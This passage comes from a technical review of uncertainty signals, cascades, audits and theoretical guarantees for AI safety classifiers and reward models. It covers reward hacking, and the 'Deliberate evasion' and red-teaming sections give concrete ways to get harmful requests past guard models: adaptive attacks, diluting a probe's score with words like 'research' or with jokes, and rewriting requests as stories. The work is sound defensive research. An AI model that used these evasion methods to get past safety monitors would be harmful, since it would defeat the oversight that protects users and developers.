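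Hahami and colleagues point out that the penalty helps only if the variance tracks real uncertainty. A variance estimated from five ensemble members has a relative error of about 71%, even if the scores are normally distributed. Their work is theoretical and includes no training runs.

Other proposals use sources of uncertainty outside the ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward where ensemble members disagree and where human annotators disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates uncertainty with ensembles or by prompting a language model.

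*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) relates a penalty on distance to the largest error a reward model could make. Suppose the reward is a linear function of a reply's activations $h$, measured from their mean on ordinary replies, and the learned weights are wrong by $\Delta$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of those activations, then

$$|\Delta^\top h| \le \sqrt{\Delta^\top \Sigma \Delta} \times D(h).$$

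The square root is the typical size of the error on ordinary replies, apart from any constant offset, and $D(h)$ is the Mahalanobis distance. A reply twice as far away can therefore have an error up to twice as large. Unlike disagreement, this limit covers errors that every ensemble member shares. But it is very loose, because even familiar replies have large distances when there are thousands of activations. It also fails if the activations don't contain the information needed to judge the reply.

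*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compares ensembles with a method that doesn't measure disagreement. The method trains a reward model whose layers each contain eight parallel sub-networks, or experts, then averages the experts' weights to get one ordinary network. Each ensemble had four reward models, combined by the mean, the lowest score or the variance penalty. In RLHF with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, training against the merged network generally led to higher scores from a larger reward model than training against any of the ensembles.

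The merged network also takes about a quarter as much compute to run as four separate models. However, scores from the larger reward model peaked and then fell, so some reward hacking remained. The comparison with ensembles covers only one base model, and the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data. The comparison does suggest that an ensemble's benefits in training can come from averaging rather than from detecting disagreement, as Abe and colleagues argued for image classifiers.

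### Deliberate evasion

Early research on image classifiers showed that a detector can do well against fixed attacks and still fail against attackers who know about it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting images altered to fool a classifier. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017), which reuses their results, lists five of the methods as effective against attackers unaware of the detector. All ten failed once the attacks took them into account.

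An uncertainty signal forces an attacker to find a harmful input that the classifier labels safe and the signal doesn't flag, but such inputs may still exist. Disagreement, confidence and distance all come from learned models, so like the classifier, each makes errors that an attacker could find.

An attacker can also target the uncertainty signal without changing the classifier's verdicts. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) shows that confidence can be made unreliable without reducing accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets seven of ten verdicts right, and its three errors are the least confident. A system that accepts the seven most confident verdicts makes no mistakes. If an attack makes the three errors the most confident instead, three of the seven accepted verdicts are wrong, but the classifier's accuracy is still 70%, so a developer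 who monitored only accuracy would not detect the attack.

Leong found that disagreement with a second safety classifier flagged 37 of 49 inputs that had evaded the first. However, attacks designed to evade both classifiers succeeded on 11 of 20 prompts.

The usual reply is that a signal can be useful even if attackers can beat it. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 gets past a guard model, and a second signal catches three-quarters of those that do. An attacker then needs 4,000 attempts on average instead of 1,000. The extra attempts take time and give the developer more chances to notice the attacker and suspend the account. In tests described by Cunningham and colleagues, paid attackers made about 113,000 attempts for each serious weakness they found in Anthropic's single classifier, so even an imperfect defence can make an attack take a lot of effort.

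The reply is weaker if a developer uses a published guard model, because attackers can practise on their own copy without anyone noticing. Once they find an input that works, many other people can reuse it. The figure of three-quarters would also be too optimistic if it came from attacks that ignored the second signal. A better test would give skilled people time to adapt to the whole system and count the attempts they need with and without the extra signal, at the same false positive rate.

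## Can a low-uncertainty "safe" verdict be trusted?

Developers already trust low-uncertainty "safe" verdicts when they use a cascade. A small classifier reads every conversation and decides the ones it is confident about, and a larger model or a person decides the rest. Leaving the confident verdicts unchecked saves compute, but it makes the system's safety depend on how many harmful conversations the classifier confidently labels safe.

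### How cascades divide the work

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested a cascade for recognising high-stakes conversations, those in which a chatbot's output could lead to serious harm. A probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B scored every conversation, and a language model then read the $k$% with scores closest to the median. For those conversations, the system averaged the two scores. The researchers used the median because the probe was poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 did not mark the point where the probe was most likely to be wrong.

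On its own, the probe averaged an AUROC of 91.6% across six test sets, compared with 92.9% for the best language model. It needed about a millionth of the computation of a medium-sized language model. When the second stage was a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, sending it 40% of the conversations worked as well as sending it all of them. Some second stages improved the result even though they were weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two stages made different errors.

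Recall at a 1% false positive rate was much less impressive, at 43% for the probe and 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest a first stage with a false positive rate of 20–40%, because a false alarm there only uses extra computation. In the running example, the second stage would have to process 200,000 to 400,000 harmless conversations a day.

The median rule also depends on the test sets, in which half the conversations were high-stakes, so the median lies roughly at the boundary between high-stakes and other conversations. In traffic that is 0.1% harmful, the median is an ordinary harmless conversation. Sending the middle 10% of a million such conversations to a language model would mean rechecking 100,000 typical ones and skipping the most suspicious. McKenzie and colleagues themselves advise against using this routing rule in a deployed system.

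Kramár and colleagues instead used validation data to set their cascade's two thresholds. When they sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than with either the probe or Flash alone. They estimated that such a cascade costs about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

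Write $S$ for the probe's score and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ for the lower and upper thresholds. The share of harmful prompts that the whole cascade misses is

$$P(S \le \tau_1 \mid \text{harmful}) + P(\tau_1 < S < \tau_2 \text{ and the second stage answers "safe"} \mid \text{harmful}).$$

A better second stage reduces only the second term. Suppose that 60 of the 100 missed conversations in the running example score below $\tau_1$ and 40 score between the thresholds. A perfect second stage would raise recall from 90% to 94%, and raising it further would require moving $\tau_1$. Anthropic's cascade has the same kind of limit.

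McKenzie and colleagues found some probe errors that show how a harmful conversation can get a low score. Their probe gives each token a score and a weight, then takes the weighted average. In a prompt about a signal jammer, "jammer" had a high score, but most of the weight went to "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes. Jokes sometimes lowered the score too, as did asking for a three-day Barcelona itinerary before asking for help with harassing people. Users can do any of these things deliberately to lower the score.

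### Asking a second model whether the first is right

A developer can also train a separate model to predict whether a guard model's verdict is correct, and accept only verdicts with a high predicted chance of being correct. *CorrectGuard* tested this on three guard models and 13 public datasets. Each correctness model was trained on 12 of the datasets and tested on the thirteenth, so the test measured performance on unfamiliar data.

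The best result was for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. A correctness model based on Qwen2.5 7B could accept about 36% of Qwen3Guard's verdicts with an error rate of 10% among those accepted, or 60% with an error rate of 20%. For the other two guards, the best correctness models accepted smaller shares at the 10% error rate, down to 24%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the 10% cut-off was set using the test data's labels, which a developer wouldn't have for new traffic. The developer couldn't rely on the predicted probabilities to set the cut-off either, because every correctness model had an expected calibration error above 20%.

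A correctness model for a two-label guard is effectively another safety classifier, because predicting that "safe" is wrong amounts to predicting "unsafe". When GPT-5.4 served as the correctness model for Qwen3Guard, its best version judged 79% of the verdicts correctly, compared with 68% for trusting every verdict. GPT-5.4 classifying the inputs directly would be a more demanding baseline, and a relevant one, since a developer who can afford to run it on every conversation may not need the weaker guard.

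The 10% error rate is also hard to convert into a rate of missed attacks. It includes both false alarms and wrong "safe" verdicts, and eight of the 13 datasets are collections of attacks or harmful requests, so harmful inputs are much more common in them than in ordinary traffic.

### Two ways to count the same misses

In the running example, 989,010 of the 989,110 "safe" verdicts are right, which is 99.99%. The same classifier passes 100 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, or 10%. Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions:

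$$P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{"safe"}) = 99.99\%, \qquad P(\text{"safe"} \mid \text{harmful}) = 10\%.$$

The first depends mostly on how rare harm is. The table shows what happens if the classifier misses more harmful conversations while its false alarms stay the same.

| Harmful conversations missed | "Safe" verdicts that are right | Harmful conversations that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.99% | 10% |
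| 500 | 99.95% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.90% | 100% |

A developer who reports that "safe" verdicts are 99.9% reliable has therefore provided almost no evidence that the classifier works.

Adding an uncertainty signal doesn't change this. Suppose the system treats the least uncertain 90% of "safe" verdicts as settled, and 70 of the 100 misses are among them. These settled verdicts are right 99.992% of the time, barely more than the 99.990% for all "safe" verdicts. The number that matters for safety is the share of harmful conversations that get a low-uncertainty "safe" verdict, here 7%. A signal that sorted verdicts at random would leave 90 misses among the settled ones, or 9% of harmful conversations.

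The signal accounts for the difference between 7% and 9%, which is 20 more harmful conversations a day among those whose verdicts reviewers could check. A developer needs conversations known to be harmful to measure this difference, because accuracy on ordinary traffic would hardly reveal it.

### When confidence and agreement deserve trust

On familiar data, less confident verdicts are more likely to be wrong, as Na's abstention test showed. This pattern partly holds on unfamiliar data. In the best case in *CorrectGuard*, the fifth of a guard's verdicts that the correctness model rated highest were right about 37 percentage points more often than the fifth it rated lowest.

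Kramár and colleagues tested cascades in which a probe sends some cases to a language model, and their results give another reason to trust confident verdicts. Beyond a certain point, sending more of the probe's confident cases to the language model raised the weighted error, so on average the probe's verdicts on those cases were at least as good as the language model's. However, the error measure weights false alarms heavily, so this is weaker evidence about missed attacks.

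Theory offers a stronger, though conditional, reason to trust unanimous verdicts. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that holds many models of its environment and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. The agent considers the most plausible models, adding them until they hold a share $\beta$ of the total weight, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case outcome among them. If a mentor seems likely to do much better, the agent lets the mentor choose the action.

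They prove that $\beta$ can be set so that, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, the agent never causes a given kind of event that has not happened before. The designers don't have to specify the event in advance, but it must belong to a broad class. The true environment must be among the agent's models and have enough weight when the agent acts. A model with a weight above $1-\beta$ is always included, because the excluded models have a total weight below that.

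In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions. They consider a set of theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. A majority vote among the theories could overrule the correct one. But the highest probability of harm that any theory predicts can't be lower than the correct theory's prediction, so if the highest prediction is within the acceptable limit, the true probability is too.

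In the formal version, the committee contains every theory whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the truth's prior weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{i \,\in\, \text{committee}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

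at every step. The proof follows the weight of the true theory as data arrive. The reciprocal of this weight does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory therefore always keeps at least $\delta$ times its prior weight. That is more than $\alpha$, and the combined weight of any set of theories is at most 1, so the true theory always qualifies for the committee.

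The guarantee can make the guardrail very cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested it in a small simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions and "explodes" if the reward is too high. The game had 1,024 theories with equal prior weight, so a 95% guarantee required an $\alpha$ below 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing harm.

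### Is the right rule in the ensemble?

An ensemble of five guard models resembles such a committee, but the condition is hard to satisfy. Nobody has calculated the members' weights, and nothing ensures that any of the five is close to the correct rule. El-Yaniv and Wiener's guarantee also fails if the correct rule is not among the candidates.

The condition needs to hold only for the input being judged, so one can test it by measuring how often at least one member recognises a harmful conversation. The MOOD ensemble came close to this test because its score was the highest of its five members' scores. It caught almost no insecure code or hidden tool calls, so apparently no member was near the correct rule on those failures, and their agreement did not bound the error.

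Wrong labels can exclude the right rule from an ensemble. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when someone records harm. While the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so their relative weights stay the same. Once the records contain an error, the data favour the theory about records. A sufficiently inclusive ensemble would keep both theories until the first such error. Guard models trained to reproduce annotators' labels all resemble the theory about records, so they can all repeat the same labelling mistake.

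The theory also assumes accurate calculations. The open problems that Bengio and colleagues list include how to correct for the errors of a learned approximation and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit them. One way to exploit such errors is to search for inputs that fool every ensemble member, as in the previous section.

### Searching for a classifier that disagrees

An ordinary ensemble contains whatever classifiers training happens to produce. A tougher test is to look for a classifier that agrees with the guard model on familiar data but disagrees with it as often as possible on new data. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, call this classifier a critic and use it to bound the guard model's error rate on the new data without needing labels for that data.

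For a guard $h$ and a critic $h'$, the disagreement discrepancy is

$$\Delta(h, h') = \text{disagreement on new data} - \text{disagreement on familiar data}.$$

If the critic were the true labelling rule $y^*$, its disagreements with the guard would be the guard's errors, so

$$\text{error on new data} = \text{error on familiar data} + \Delta(h, y^*).$$

Nobody knows $y^*$ on the new data, but the critic stands in for it. The assumption is that the search finds a critic whose discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true rule. With $n_S$ labelled familiar cases and $n_T$ unlabelled new ones, the following bound then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

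$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{measured familiar error} + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2 n_S n_T}}.$$

Suppose a guard is wrong on 5% of familiar conversations, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of those and 20% of new ones. The discrepancy is 18 points, so the first two terms add up to 23%. With 10,000 conversations of each kind and $\delta$ = 0.01, the last term adds 3.4 points, which brings the bound to 26.4%.

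Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image benchmarks with many kinds of shift. For networks trained in ordinary ways, a critic that used all the network's features gave a valid bound every time, but the bound was off by 28 points on average. A critic that used only the logits gave valid bounds in 98.9% of cases and was off by 15 points. Four existing methods for estimating error were off by only 7 to 11 points on average, but they underestimated the error in at least 70% of cases.

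The assumption is least likely to hold when the network has lost the information a critic would need. Some training methods teach the network to represent familiar and new images similarly, which also makes it harder for a critic to agree on one set and disagree on the other. For such networks, the logit-based bound was valid only 75% of the time. Feature collapse in a guard model would have a similar effect. If a dishonest report of a function call has the same activations as an honest one, a critic that reads those activations must give both the same label. The critic then finds no disagreement, so the bound is too low.

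Rosenfeld and Garg defend the assumption partly by arguing that nobody chooses the new data or the true labels to defeat the classifier. That argument is reasonable for photographs from a different camera, but not for jailbreaks.

The search can also fall short. Gradient methods can't directly maximise the number of disagreements, so the search optimises a smooth substitute. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that the substitute Rosenfeld and Garg used can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data. The discrepancy is then too small, which makes the bound too small. Their replacement found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested, and it was clearly more robust when they chose the new data adversarially.

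This flaw should not affect a guard model with only two labels. Searching for a critic is then ordinary logistic regression, where the labels are the guard's verdicts on the familiar data and the opposite of its verdicts on the new data. Logistic regression finds the best critic if the data are unlimited and the critic can represent every rule. A linear critic can't represent every rule, so the result may still be too low.

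Even a valid bound would be too coarse for missed attacks. It covers the average error over a whole dataset and doesn't separate misses from false alarms. In the running example, misses are about 0.01% of all conversations. Shrinking the formula's sampling term to that size would take more than a billion conversations of each kind, and the familiar ones would all need labels.

### What an audit can establish

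A developer can avoid assumptions about hypotheses by having people check a random sample of "safe" verdicts. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 and find no harmful conversations. If a share $p$ of all conversations judged "safe" were harmful, the probability of finding none in the sample would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. This falls to 5% at $p$ = 0.1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of conversations judged "safe" are harmful. In general, if reviewers find none in a sample of $n$, the 95% upper limit is about $3/n$.

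With 989,110 "safe" verdicts a day, an error rate of 0.1% among them allows about 990 misses. The running example has only 1,000 harmful conversations a day, so the audit has barely ruled out a classifier that catches nothing.

The next table extends the calculation. The fourth column assumes that reviewers also check the flagged conversations and so know that the classifier catches 900 harmful ones. The last column gives the chance that the sample contains no harmful conversations if the classifier misses 100 a day.

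| "Safe" verdicts checked, none harmful | Limit on share that are harmful | Limit on misses per day | Limit on share of harmful conversations missed | Chance of a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 52% | 74% |
| 9,900 | 0.03% | 300 | 25% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 10% | 5% |

To establish a limit of 100 misses a day, reviewers must check about 30,000 verdicts and find no misses. This would take about three days at the rate of 9,900 a day assumed earlier. If the classifier does miss 100 a day, a sample of that size will probably contain some of them. The expected number is three, and finding three would raise the limit to about 260. The classifier would have to miss considerably fewer than 100 a day to have a good chance of passing the audit.

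The same arithmetic applies to an audit of low-uncertainty verdicts alone. Reviewers have to pick these verdicts at random. If they check only the ones that the uncertainty signal ranks as most doubtful, they will find more misses per hour but learn nothing about the least doubtful ones. They could sensibly split their time between doubtful verdicts and a random sample of the others.

These limits also assume that reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they read. If they notice only half, every limit on misses doubles. A reviewer can easily overlook an extra tool call in a long agent trace. Reviewers who follow the guidelines that produced the training labels will also repeat any mistake in those guidelines.

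An audit's results apply only to the kind of traffic it sampled. If the developer updates the chatbot a probe runs on, or users discover a new jailbreak, the probe's confidence can stay high while its accuracy collapses. The developer then needs a new audit, even if the last one ended the day before.

### Starting from harmful cases

Measuring the share of harmful conversations that pass takes far fewer cases if every test case is harmful. If none of 300 harmful conversations gets a confident "safe" verdict, the 95% upper confidence limit on that share is 1%. A random audit needs 30,000 verdicts to reach a limit of 10%. The 1% limit applies only to harmful conversations like the 300 tested, though.

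Targeted red-teaming, in which people or models try to get harmful requests past the classifier, extends the test to harder cases. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite cyberattack requests as stories that contained the attack. Since rewriting can make a request harmless, they used another model to check that the chatbot's reply was still harmful. The table gives the share of attacks missed by the probe they selected for their cascades and by Gemini 2.5 Flash alone.

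| Attacks missed | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests hidden in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe and Flash do equally well on the short requests. Rewriting the requests as stories makes the probe miss about five times as many and Flash more than twice as many. A developer who tested only short requests and known jailbreaks would have concluded that the probe was at least as good as Flash. These figures include misses that score close to the threshold, which a cascade could still send to Flash. A developer using a cascade should also count the attacks that score below the lower threshold, because the cascade doesn't send those to Flash.

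The red team did not need an elaborate method, since having a model refine each attack in response to feedback was not significantly better than a single rewrite. A low miss rate against one method of attack does not guarantee a low miss rate against another, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Red-teaming mostly finds new ways to disguise known kinds of harm. To test how a guard handles unknown kinds, a developer can leave each known kind out of the training data in turn, as Feng and colleagues did, and measure how often the guard confidently labels the omitted kind "safe". This requires retraining the guard each time, so the results apply directly to the retrained versions and only indirectly to the final one.

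The number of failure types tested matters more here than the number of conversations. Even if a guard had reliably caught all seven of MOOD's unseen failure types, and those were a random sample of possible types, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of types it can't catch would be 35%. Lowering that limit to 10% would take about 30 types. But developers can't draw failure types at random, because they can only test the ones that someone has thought of.
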